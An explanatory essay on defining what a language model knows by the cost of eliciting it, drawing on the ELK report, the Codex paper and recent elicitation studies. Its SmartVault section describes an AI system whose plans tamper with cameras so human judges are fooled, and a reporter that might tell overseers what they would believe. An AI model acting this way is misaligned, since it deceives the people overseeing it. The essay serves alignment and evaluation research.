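# Defining what a model knows by the cost of eliciting it

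## Why measure what a model knows by the cost of getting it out

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It often holds information that does not appear in its ordinary answers, which AI safety researchers call latent knowledge. Some of them propose to define this knowledge by the cost of eliciting it. Under this definition, a model knows a fact if it takes little data, computation or further training to make the model report it.

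Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets back more quiz questions. She tries a few hundred other countries and regions, and nearly every reply is useless. She then trains the model on twenty questions and answers, none about Burkina Faso, and asks again. The model answers "Ouagadougou", and most of its other replies are right too. Did it know the capitals before the training? The twenty examples did not contain them, so the model must have got them from somewhere else. The examples could, however, teach it the convention that a question calls for a short answer.

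The inference would be much weaker if the questions had asked for plurals in an invented language with a single rule. Twenty examples might have taught the model that rule, and it would then have answered hundreds of new questions without having known any of the answers beforehand.

Something close to the quiz on capitals happens with real models. In *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that as few as 60 training examples were enough to get four models from three families to answer questions. They describe the examples as activating knowledge the models already had. That is an interpretation, and defining knowledge by the cost of eliciting it is an attempt to say when that interpretation is correct.

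### Pretraining, prompts, fine-tuning and probes

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its predictions. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge during pretraining, and later training only brings that knowledge out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) collect the evidence people offer for this view in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, and nearly all of it concerns how little it takes to adapt a pretrained model.

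Prompting is the lightest way to adapt a model. It changes the input text and leaves the parameters alone. A prompt can contain instructions, a few worked examples, or just a better framing of the question. With a carefully designed prompt, a model that has only been pretrained can follow instructions.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, which changes the model's parameters, though not necessarily many of them. One common method adds a small set of trainable parameters, less than 1% of the model's total, and leaves the rest frozen. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples made a pretrained model follow instructions well.

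A probe is a small classifier trained to read an answer from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, instead of relying on the answer the model gives. Given the activations for the sentence "Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso", a probe might output "true". Some methods find this information in the activations without using any labelled answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites one of these methods, along with evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be right, to support the view that a model often has relevant knowledge before it reliably expresses it.

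All of these are elicitation procedures, meaning anything people do to make a model report a fact. The elicitation cost of a fact is the least amount of some stated resource, such as training examples, that a procedure needs to reach a stated accuracy. A definition of knowledge then needs a threshold, the cost below which the fact counts as known. In the quiz on capitals, the measured cost was at most twenty examples. It might have been as low as three, but nobody tested that few.

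### The SmartVault

Anyone can check a model's answer about a capital city by looking it up. The question of what a model knows matters more when the model is better informed than the people who use it, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building to show why. The paper came out of the Alignment Research Center, which saw the problem as central to making powerful AI systems safe.

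The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many locks, doors and other devices for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is a predictor, which takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good rating.

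But some sequences of actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would still look fine, so a human judge would approve it. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently elaborate plan might fool all the cameras, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect a diamond from her own security system is already in a bad position.

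The predictor, however, seems to have the missing information. It correctly predicts what the camera will show after the tampering, and it could hardly do so if nothing inside it reflected the tampering. The proposal is therefore to add a reporter, a second output branch that shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on, and to train it to answer plain-language questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answers "no", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

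The owner can train the reporter only on easy cases, where people can tell what happened and so supply correct answers. She has to hope that it goes on answering correctly in the hard ones. (It might learn instead to say what a human viewer would believe, which is a different thing whenever the viewer is fooled.)

Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks and rely on intuition to claim that the predictor knows about the tampering. A cost criterion replaces that intuition with a test of how much training the reporter needs before it answers correctly.

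### The definition in the Codex paper

An early definition of this kind appears in an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, OpenAI's language model for writing computer programs. In it, Chen, Tworek and colleagues looked for faults that would persist or get worse as models improved. They expected one such fault to be that Codex would continue buggy code with more buggy code, even if it could write better code, because its training rewarded likely continuations. To show this, they had to separate what the model cannot do from what it can do but doesn't, so they needed a definition of "capable".

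A model is capable of a task X, on their account, if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it. Either of two conditions is enough. The first is that someone can make the model perform X by prompt engineering, "by fine-tuning on a much smaller quantity of data than ...", by direct surgery on the model, or by any other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". The second is that the model is capable of some other task Y, and "we know the model needs to do X in order to solve Y". Adding three-digit numbers, for example, seems to require adding single digits. The argument that the SmartVault's predictor knows about the tampering has the same form.

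Both clauses state only sufficient conditions, so if twenty examples fail to bring out an answer, the model may or may not have it. The first clause is also partly circular, since it separates eliciting from teaching by requiring a technique that elicits rather than teaches. The only measurable condition is the "much smaller" quantity of data, and Chen and colleagues do not say how much smaller it must be.

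Codex is an example from the high-cost end of the scale. Before any training on code, a GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the 164 programming problems in Chen and colleagues' test set. After fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of code, it solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt. That much data suggests that fine-tuning taught the skill, and so does the finding that starting from a pretrained language model brought no observable improvement in the final result. But the models that started from GPT learned faster. Pretraining had made programming easier to learn without supplying the ability. A measured cost can capture this partial benefit, which a verdict of "capable" or "not capable" would miss.

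To apply the definition, they took 30 of the problems and wrote a solution for each with a subtle bug, so that the code runs without errors but gives a wrong answer. Before each test problem they placed three correct examples, three buggy ones, or none. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped a little. Its performance after correct examples showed that it could do better, which meets the first clause of the definition, with a prompt as the elicitation procedure.

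To call the model misaligned, they also needed it to be capable of telling when the user wanted correct code. They assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to detect the instruction, but did not run the fine-tuning. They also considered the objection that buggy prompts simply confuse the model, making it incapable of writing good code after them. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the model had seen plenty of similar bugs in the public code it was trained on.

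Beth Barnes (2021), one of the co-authors, repeated both clauses in a call for other researchers to measure alignment in existing models. "Determining what a model knows in general is hard", she wrote, and she wanted to see projects that developed general methods for deciding whether a model knows something. She suggested, among other things, testing whether the probabilities a model assigns to a line of code show that the line has a bug. If they do, she would conclude that the model often knows about bugs it does not mention.

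She also proposed a useful restriction on prompts. A better prompt is evidence of hidden ability only if it adds no information about the task, meaning that it would not help a human do the task better. Nobody had an equivalent for fine-tuning. A reply in the discussion under Barnes's post says that the training should be minimal, so that it reveals what the model knew and adds nothing, and then admits to having no precise definition of "minimal". (Commenters also disputed whether anyone can apply the second clause without looking inside the model.)

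### What a cost criterion offers

The most obvious advantage of this definition is that people can measure how hard the knowledge is to elicit. Anyone with access to a model can train it on ten examples, then on a hundred, and record the accuracy each time. Failure to elicit an ability is also evidence that the model lacks it, though never conclusive evidence. *More detailed proposal for measuring alignment of current models*, a follow-up to Barnes's call, argues that for models trained on an automatic reward, training a model on a task and finding that it still fails is about as good a method as anyone has for showing that it lacks the ability.

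Some evidence also suggests that low cost and prior knowledge go together. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical vocabulary in which each term has an identifier. The experimenters fine-tuned models on pairs of terms and identifiers and tracked how soon the models learned each pair. Some pairs were latent at the start, meaning the pretrained model had the information but did not reliably produce it as its most likely answer. Latency in this sense was the strongest predictor of fast learning. Fine-tuning probably only had to strengthen a weak existing association, though the experimenters did not examine the mechanism directly. The study covers one vocabulary of rather arbitrary codes, so it does not show that the link between cost and knowledge holds for facts in general.

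A cost criterion also does not require a theory of belief. Researchers can count training examples without settling whether a neural network can believe anything, which philosophers may dispute for a long time. Leaving "knowledge" undefined has already caused confusion about the superficial alignment hypothesis, because supporters and critics can agree on every measurement and still disagree about what the word means. Vergara-Browne and colleagues observe that supporters point to how little data or how few parameters a model needs, while critics take "knowledge" to imply that performance should reach its ceiling very easily, and then show that on many tasks it does not.

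For safety, the most important reason is that the cost of elicitation tracks what someone could actually get out of the model. Two models may do equally badly on a dangerous task, one because it lacks the ability and the other because its ability is latent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that it may be impossible to tell the models apart by comparing their behaviour before further training, and that people with few resources might unlock the latent ability with very little data and computation.

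Eliciting a capability can take very little training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap that elicitation aims to close. *Bits That Count* finds that a few bits of information in a single example are often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release. Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities therefore often fine-tune the model first, up to some budget.

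### What a user of the definition has to settle

Before the tester in the quiz on capitals can say that the model knew the answers, she has to decide whether her claim is about Ouagadougou or about capitals in general, because a test of one may not support a claim about the other. She also has to choose what to count, since a procedure that needs few examples may need a lot of computation. Finally, as with the invented plurals, she has to ask whether the training brought out answers the model already had or taught it new ones. If she searched through thousands of prompts, the search itself may have supplied the answer, and if she fine-tuned the model, she will want to know how much it learned along the way.

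It makes sense to ask where the threshold lies only after that, and why twenty examples should count as little effort and two thousand perhaps should not. Any threshold will exclude some awkward cases, such as a fact that the model stores, or even relies on, but reports only after a great deal of effort. An answer that is easy to elicit may also be false, which is easy to detect for questions about capitals and very hard in the SmartVault. An evaluator who has to certify a model before release faces the same questions with a fixed budget, and has to decide what she can conclude if she fails to elicit a dangerous capability within it.

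## Deciding whether the claim covers one fact or many

"The model knows that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso" is not yet specific enough to test. A cost-based definition turns it into a statement with six blanks:

> Model M knows the answers to the questions in set Q if some procedure of type P gets M to answer at least a share A of them correctly, using less than T of resource R.

The tester has to fill in all six, and some take more care than others. Even the model can be ambiguous, because a pretrained model and the chatbot that developers make from it are different models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count the tokenizer, which cuts text into word fragments, as part of the model. They describe the questions with the possible inputs and outputs, a rule for scoring an answer, and a probability for each input, which determines how much each question contributes to the score.

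The claim must also limit which procedures are permitted. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the program that adapts a model to a task, but they do not count the software libraries it calls. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a whole program in a library. Someone could similarly abuse a test of knowledge by using a procedure that looks up the capitals in an encyclopedia.

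In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, the resource is the number of parameters trained. One accuracy target was to close 95% of the gap between the pretrained model's performance and its performance after full fine-tuning, which required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. If the pretrained model scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 60%, the target would be a score of 58%, not 95%.

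The Codex paper's definition leaves the accuracy unspecified and the threshold vague. Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave the threshold open on purpose, because they see no principled way to choose a single value. Leaving Q unspecified is more serious, because it can make the whole definition useless.

### Why the definition fails for a single fact

Suppose Q contains one yes-or-no question, such as whether the SmartVault's diamond is still on its pedestal after a particular sequence of actions. The tester has two prompts, "Answer yes to the next question" and "Answer no to the next question", and one of them produces the correct answer. Choosing between them takes one bit, so the tester needs only that bit, plus the wording the two prompts share, to elicit the fact from any model that can repeat a word. Any threshold that admits a real elicitation procedure will also admit this one.

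If we apply the definition one fact at a time, every such model therefore counts as knowing every yes-or-no truth, including those nobody has discovered. The definition only requires that some procedure can elicit the truth with little effort. One of the two prompts does this, even if nobody can tell which, and the other elicits the false answer just as easily.

Beth Barnes's restriction that prompts should not help a human do the task better rules out these two. It doesn't rule out a choice between two innocent-looking prompts, one of which happens to make the model more likely to answer "yes". Someone who knows the answer and picks the prompt accordingly still gives the model that bit of information.

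Teaching a fact with more possible answers takes more information, but not much more. Cywiński and Ryd (2025) studied a model that gives hints about a secret word, as in the game Taboo, without saying it. They recovered the word, "dance", from the model's internal activations. One of their tools, the logit lens, converts intermediate activations into probabilities for words. If the secret could have been any of 1,024 equally likely words, naming it takes ten bits. A method that nobody had adjusted to this word would find it by luck about once in a thousand attempts, so a success is evidence that the model knows the word. But ten bits of adjustment would be enough for the method to supply the word itself.

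Ten bits is also far too small to detect if the tester measures cost by program length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that when a task has no input and only one correct output, their measure reduces to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints that output. This length depends on the programming language, and the only guarantee is that the lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant. Anyone can design a language in which the one-bit program "1" prints "Ouagadougou". The Python scripts in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments took between about 2,000 and 8,400 bits, not counting any examples or trained parameters.

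One fact is also too few for a more general reason. Donoway and colleagues point out that quantities such as entropy are averages over a distribution and do not belong to any single outcome. The answer about the diamond carries one bit of information only relative to the other possible answer.

### A thousand facts

The remedy is to ask about many facts at once, so that handing over the answers takes a lot of information. Take 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, with "yes" and "no" equally likely, which gives 2^1000 possible answer keys. How much information would someone with the key need to give a model that knows none of the answers to bring it to 95% accuracy?

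She could give it 900 of the answers and let it guess the other 100, of which it would get about 50 right. That takes 900 bits. She can do better, because she doesn't mind which 50 answers are wrong. Any one sheet of 1,000 answers is at least 95% correct for all the keys that differ from it in at most 50 places, and there are at most about 2^286 of those. The exponent is 1,000 × H(0.05), where H is the binary entropy:

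H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so H(0.05) ≈ 0.286.

To have a good enough sheet for every possible key, she needs at least 2^1000 / 2^286 = 2^714 different sheets. Telling the model which one to use takes

1,000 × (1 − H(0.05)) ≈ 714 bits.

Suppose the elicitation procedure carried only 100 bits about the answers. If those bits listed 100 of the answers, an ignorant model would score about 55%. If they gave the majority answer for each of 100 groups of ten questions, it would score about 62%. The best possible code has an error rate e that satisfies 1,000 × (1 − H(e)) = 100, so e is about 0.32 and accuracy is about 68%. By the same formula, 95% accuracy requires about 714 bits, so if the model reaches 95%, roughly 614 bits must have come from somewhere other than the procedure, and they came from the model if the procedure had no other source to draw on.

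An ignorant model could not plausibly pass by luck. With 100 bits, someone can steer it to at most 2^100 different answer sheets, which together would pass on at most 2^386 of the 2^1000 possible answer keys. The chance that a randomly drawn key is one of these is at most 1 in 2^614.

The subtraction has the same form as Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition of the information a model contains about a task. They take the length of the shortest program that solves the task without the model and subtract the length of the shortest program that solves it with the model. For most real tasks, nobody can estimate the first length well. The thousand facts are an artificial example, but they make that length easy to calculate.

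Only information that depends on the answers counts towards the 100 bits. A prompt of several pages carries none if its author neither saw the answer key nor tested the prompt against it. Twenty labelled examples drawn at random carry at most twenty bits. A model that learned only those twenty answers and guessed the rest would score about 51% (the twenty it was given, plus half of the other 980). If fine-tuning on the twenty examples brings a model to 95%, nearly all of the 714 bits came from the model.

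The set also has to be too large for the procedure to teach. With only 140 facts, 100 bits could in principle teach the whole set at 95% accuracy, so a high score would not be evidence of what the model already knew. At this accuracy, the tester needs more than 1.4 evenly split facts for every bit the procedure carries.

### Unbalanced answers, linked answers and short rules

The figure of 714 bits holds only if the facts are balanced and independent, and few real sets are. If 80% of the answers are "no", an ignorant model needs only about 436 bits to reach 95% accuracy. If 90% are "no", it needs about 183. If 95% are "no", it can reach that accuracy without further help by always answering "no". The tester can avoid this imbalance by choosing equal numbers of questions with each answer.

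Links between the answers are harder to spot. Suppose the questions ask, for every pair among 50 cities, which of the two is further north. That makes 1,225 questions, and the formula for independent facts gives 874 bits. But all the answers follow from the north-to-south order of the cities, which takes only about 214 bits to specify. A procedure carrying about 214 bits could therefore teach every answer correctly.

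In the extreme case, one short rule is enough to answer many questions. The answers to a thousand questions about whether a number is prime follow no simple pattern, but a model that can do the arithmetic could answer them all if given a sentence of instructions on how to look for divisors. A high score would then show that the model could follow the rule, but not that it already knew which numbers were prime, or even what a prime was.

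Donoway and colleagues describe how one example can be enough to pick out a rule, which they call hypothesis collapse. Suppose a learner considers m rules equally likely, then sees an example that fits only one of them. Its uncertainty about the rule falls from log₂ m bits to zero, even if the label was just "yes" or "no". With 1,024 rules, one label provides ten bits. This happens only when the label is a surprise. If just one rule in 1,024 predicts "yes", the learner should expect to see "no" nearly every time, which would eliminate only that one rule. On average, a yes-or-no label cannot provide more than one bit about the rule, because the information two quantities share never exceeds the uncertainty in either. Donoway and colleagues incorrectly claim in one passage that it can. A tester who deliberately picks the revealing example can still convey a lot with it.

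They use hypothesis collapse to explain why a few examples can elicit so much. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example is enough to show which kind of answer the user wants. The arithmetic still comes from the model. With the plurals of an invented language, a message with the same number of bits might instead show the model which of the possible rules is true, and the model would then have learned something about the language. So we can't tell the two cases apart by counting bits alone.

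The calculation is safest for facts that no short rule covers. The Human Phenotype Ontology's pairings of medical terms with identifiers are close to this kind of fact. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 of these pairs. If the identifiers had been assigned at random, even someone with a list of all 800 would need about 6,600 bits to match them all to their terms. The real identifiers are probably slightly less random, since related terms may have received neighbouring numbers, but a few examples seem unlikely to teach the rest.

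Most knowledge that people want to test for, such as programming, chemistry and the behaviour of cameras, is full of rules, so the number of bits that must have come from the model may be much smaller than the number of questions suggests. The tester then needs other evidence, such as experiments with held-out facts.

### From the set back to one fact

A tester can still support the claim that a model knows a single fact, such as that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso. She fixes a set of facts in advance, say the capitals of all countries, and keeps Burkina Faso out of everything she uses to choose or train the procedure. She then checks that the procedure's cost is below the threshold and that it reaches the required accuracy on the set. If the model also answers "Ouagadougou", she counts that fact as known along with the others. Her evidence that the answer came from the model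 is that the same low-cost procedure elicited so many other answers that it could not have supplied them itself.

Christiano and colleagues reason similarly about what could serve as a "certificate" that an answer is good. They argue that if a function is the fastest one that answers a broad range of questions well, this is evidence that its answer to a further question is good too. The resource they consider is computing time rather than data, but in both cases performance on many other questions supports the answer to one.

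The strength of the support depends on the accuracy. Suppose a model knows some of the 1,000 yes-or-no facts and guesses the rest with even odds. If it scores 95%, it knows about 900 and gets another 50 right by luck, so about one in nineteen of its correct answers is a lucky guess. If it scores 60%, it knows about 200 and guesses another 400 correctly. Two thirds of its correct answers are then luck, so a correct answer to any one question is poor evidence that the model knew it. Luck is much less of a problem with capitals, because a model is unlikely to name the right city by chance.

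Each model has only one secret word, so there may be no larger set of questions whose results could support the answer about that word. The tester can make such a set by training more models with other secret words and applying the same method to all of them without adjustment. If each word is one of 1,024, recovering all the words from twenty models takes 200 bits, which a fixed method could not have supplied. Q then contains one question about each model, and the method's reliability on the other models supports its answer about this one.

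### Choosing the set

The fact that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso belongs to many sets, including facts about world capitals, West African capitals and Burkina Faso. Whether a model counts as knowing it can depend on which set the tester picks. For example, after twenty training examples, a model might get 99% of 150 national capitals right and half of 50 regional capitals. It would pass a 95% requirement on the national capitals, but on all 200 it would score about 87% and fail. A tester who used the wider set could not say by this test that the model knew the capital of Burkina Faso, even though it gave the same answer in both cases.

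A set of questions that is too wide can hide what a model knows. Donoway and colleagues calculate how much a rule contributes when it applies to only a fraction of the questions. A rule that saves one bit on each question it covers, and covers 2% of them, saves an average of 0.02 bits per question. Similarly, a model that knows all twenty questions about one disease, and guesses between two answers on the other 980, scores about 51%. That average would mislead someone worried about the disease, because it makes the model look ignorant.

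A set that is too narrow can make a model appear to know facts it only guessed. A model that guesses will get about 500 of the 1,000 facts right. If the tester then defines Q as those 500, the model scores 100% with no apparent elicitation cost. But she needs the answer key to choose them, and specifying which 500 to keep takes about 995 bits, almost as many as the full key. The description of Q now contains the answers that the elicitation procedure would otherwise have had to supply.

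It is therefore safest to choose the set before seeing any of the model's answers, and to pick one that a short phrase can describe, such as "the capitals of all countries". If she has to choose afterwards, she should count the bits needed to specify the set as part of the procedure. Picking one of a thousand sensible descriptions takes about ten bits, which is little compared with 614.

This still leaves several reasonable sets, and the definition doesn't favour any of them, so the choice has to depend on the purpose of the test. Someone building a geography quiz needs the model to be right about capitals in general. The owner of the SmartVault asks one question about many situations, each with its own answer, and she cares about those in which a plan might fool the camera. If she fills her set with ordinary days on which the diamond plainly stays put, a reporter can score 100% without being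 tested on any cases of tampering.

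## Choosing the unit of cost

The statement about model M doesn't yet specify the resource, R. In the quiz on capitals, we counted training examples, and twenty is very few. But if the tester fine-tuned the whole model, those twenty examples changed several billion parameters, so the same procedure would rank among the most demanding if R were the number of parameters changed. Researchers also count the answers a model generates during training, the computation it uses, and the bits of information the procedure adds.

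### Labelled examples

The number of labelled examples shows how much someone has to know about a task before she can elicit it from a model, because a person usually has to write or check each label. This number is also easy to record and compare between laboratories.

But examples differ in size. A "yes" counts as one label, and so does a page of algebra. How much an example tells a model also depends on what the model expected, and Donoway and colleagues convert labels into bits with a method that takes this into account, prequential coding. Suppose Alice has twenty questions and their answers, while Bob has only the questions. Both have copies of the same model and will train them in exactly the same way. Alice sends the answers one at a time, in a code built from the model's predictions, so that an answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. After each answer they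 both train on it, and they use the updated model to encode the next one. In total Alice sends

Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th question and answer, and pᵢ₋₁ is the model's probability after training on the first i − 1 examples.

A model might know the capitals but expect each quiz question to be followed by another question instead of an answer. It might give the first answer a probability of 1/1,024, the second 1/8, the third 1/2 and every later one 9/10. Alice then needs 10 + 3 + 1 bits for the first three answers and about 0.15 for each of the other seventeen, or about 17 bits in all. A second model expects answers from the start but cannot tell the right capital from 1,023 other cities. Earlier answers do not help it with later ones, so Alice needs 10 bits for each answer, or 200 in all. A tester who counts examples would report a cost of twenty examples for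 both models.

The number of examples also doesn't measure how much computation training uses on each one. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train models on maths, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reduces the number of problems to one, but the model still has to attempt that problem over and over.

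### Trainable parameters

The number of parameters that training may change limits how much information the training can store. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each hold 208 bits. For a thousand independent yes-or-no facts, the formula shows that 208 bits could raise a model that starts at chance to at most about 76% accuracy. A model that reached 95% after such an update must therefore have got many of the answers from a source other than the update. The number of training examples doesn't set a known limit unless the tester also knows how much information each example contained.

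*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses the number of trained parameters as its unit. Donoway and her co-authors closed up to half of the performance gap by training 10 to 100 parameters. As the number of trained parameters grows, the share of the gap closed follows an S-shaped logistic curve. This pattern held across task formats, subject areas, and model sizes and families. These parameter counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters or a better training method might need fewer.

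The parameters were chosen at random, so counting only the bits for their values leaves out little. If someone searched a model of seven billion parameters for the best hundred, recording which ones they picked would take about 2,750 bits, more than the 1,600 bits for the values. A random choice can be recorded as a short seed, from which anyone can regenerate it.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went lower still. They started from LoRA, the common fine-tuning method that leaves a model's weight matrices frozen and adds a small correction to each. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the corrected matrix is

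W′ = W + AB,

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and training changes only A and B. Even with r = 1, this adds up to about 2.5 million parameters in Qwen2.5-7B, the model at the centre of their experiments, by the count in *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Their own method, TinyLoRA, first breaks W down into its strongest components, W ≈ UΣVᵀ, and then sets

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

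The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all the model's weight matrices can share, so the whole update can have as few as one trainable number.

Morris and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. With 13 parameters trained by reinforcement learning, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 91%. Their text gives a baseline of 76%, but their results table lists 88.2% for the same model and 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version, so the gain is either about 15 points or about 3. The table takes its baselines from another group's paper, so a difference in test conditions may explain the mismatch. This matters to a tester who reports cost as a share of a gap, because the choice of baseline can change the size of the gap several times over.

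The results on harder problems are less sensitive to that discrepancy. Across six maths benchmarks, training 13 parameters raises the average score in the table from 40.3% to 50.1%, and full fine-tuning raises it to 55.2%. Training 13 parameters therefore recovers about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 recovers 87%.

The number of parameters needed also depends heavily on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions, GSM8K accuracy reached only 83%, and they report that imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They argue that this is because a model learning to imitate must fit every word of a solution, including phrasing irrelevant to the maths, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Elicitation cost is the least amount that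 any permitted procedure needs, so a tester who tried only imitation would have greatly overestimated it.

Precision matters too. In one comparison of very small updates, parameters stored at 32 bits did better than parameters stored at 16, even per byte of storage. An update of thirteen parameters can therefore vary in both storage size and performance, depending on the precision.

Morris and colleagues suggest that training so few parameters was enough because the model already knew how to solve the problems and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. They do not test this directly. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same performance, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the small number might reflect exposure to GSM8K-like problems more than any general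 skill in reasoning. All their evidence comes from maths, as they acknowledge.

### Samples and computation

The thirteen-parameter run looks very different in other units. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems, went through the set three times, and drew four attempts at each problem every time. The costs of that single run were:

| Unit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 7,500 |
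| Trained parameters | 13 |
| Attempts drawn from the model | 90,000 |
| Information in the rewards | at most 90,000 bits |
| Trained parameters, stored at 16 bits each | 208 bits |
| Computation to generate the attempts | up to about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations |

The last figure assumes that every attempt ran to the 4,096-token limit and that each token takes about two operations per parameter. It is an upper limit for generation alone, and training adds to it. Fine-tuning all seven billion parameters on the tester's twenty capitals would take a tiny fraction of that computation. So the quiz requires far fewer examples and far less computation than Morris and colleagues' procedure, but theirs trains far fewer parameters.

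The number of samples measures how many times a model has to try before it succeeds, which is useful when it is right only occasionally. This count leaves out the length of each attempt and the work of recognising a good one. In reinforcement learning, a reward that only marks an attempt right or wrong carries at most one bit. If R is the reward, k attempts at a problem give at most k × H(R) bits, where H is the entropy from the previous calculation. A model that nearly always succeeds, or nearly always fails, therefore learns little from another attempt. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives the same kind of estimate for a larger run, in which 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA update has about three million parameters in which to store them.

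Instead of training the model, someone could draw 1,024 answers to one question and pick the right one. Picking it takes at most ten bits of information, but generating the answers takes 1,024 times the computation of a single answer. A checker might be able to pick the right answer to a maths problem, but nobody can tell which answer about the SmartVault's diamond is right, so drawing more samples doesn't help.

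Computation is the closest of these measures to money and time. Someone who wants to misuse a model has to pay for computation, and Donoway and colleagues point out that it may be the main remaining barrier if a little information is enough to unlock a broad capability. But the amount of computation used is a poor guide to where an answer came from. A prompt containing the full answer key supplies every answer with almost no computation. Reinforcement learning can supply very little information even when it uses an enormous amount of computation. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes pretraining as providing a signal at every token, while reinforcement learning provides one number, often just success or failure, after an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

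Computation also grows with the size of the model. Training on the same twenty examples takes about ten times as much computation in a model ten times as large, even though Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of full fine-tuning.

### Measuring tasks by the length of a program

To compare procedures as different as a prompt and a fine-tuning run, Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn each into a computer program and measure its length in bits. They score a program P by its average performance over the inputs x of a task T:

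score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))],

where S is the rule for scoring an answer and E is the average, weighted by how probable each input is. The complexity of the task at score δ is then the length of the shortest program that does at least that well:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

This program has to be self-contained. To solve maths problems without a model, it would have to include everything about English and arithmetic that the problems require. The conditional version also lets the program use a model's weights, θ, at no charge:

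C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }.

The information the model contains about the task is the length it saves:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

This quantity is at least zero, because a program doesn't have to use the model, so access to it never makes the shortest program longer. The quantity exceeds the model's compressed size by at most a constant, because a self-contained program could include the model's weights.

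A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that b bits are enough to get a score of at least δ from it. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a pretrained model can reach a high δ with a small b on many complex tasks of practical interest. A task is complex if no short program could reach that score without the model. Under this definition of adaptability, a model's weights can be useful even if the model has never behaved usefully on its own.

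### How data, adapters and prompts become programs

For training data, the program contains a set of examples and the instructions for fine-tuning on them. Whoever runs it repeats the training and then asks the resulting model the questions. To keep the program short, the examples are compressed with a code based on the model's own predictions, as in Alice's code, so text that the model expects takes few bits. Before each training step, the program uses the model to decompress the next batch. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated the compressed sizes from the model's probabilities, which is faster than producing the compressed files.

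Letting the model compress its own training data is a sensible way to measure elicitation. A worked solution adds almost no bits if the model would have predicted every step anyway, while a surprising fact adds many. But the program must also contain the questions, because it has no other source for them. In Donoway and colleagues' method, Bob already has the questions, so the two methods can give quite different numbers of bits for the same fine-tuning run.

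An adapter, the small set of added parameters that a method such as LoRA trains, can be treated as a program that includes the parameter values. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count 16 bits per parameter towards the program's length. They also tried a variant of LoRA that learns how many parameters to use and how precisely to store each one, which can make the program shorter. The examples used to train the adapter do not count, since the program runs without them.

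A prompt becomes a program that stores compressed text, decompresses it and places it before each question. The text might be a few worked examples, perhaps with an explanation of the task. In all three cases, the length of the Python script counts toward the cost.

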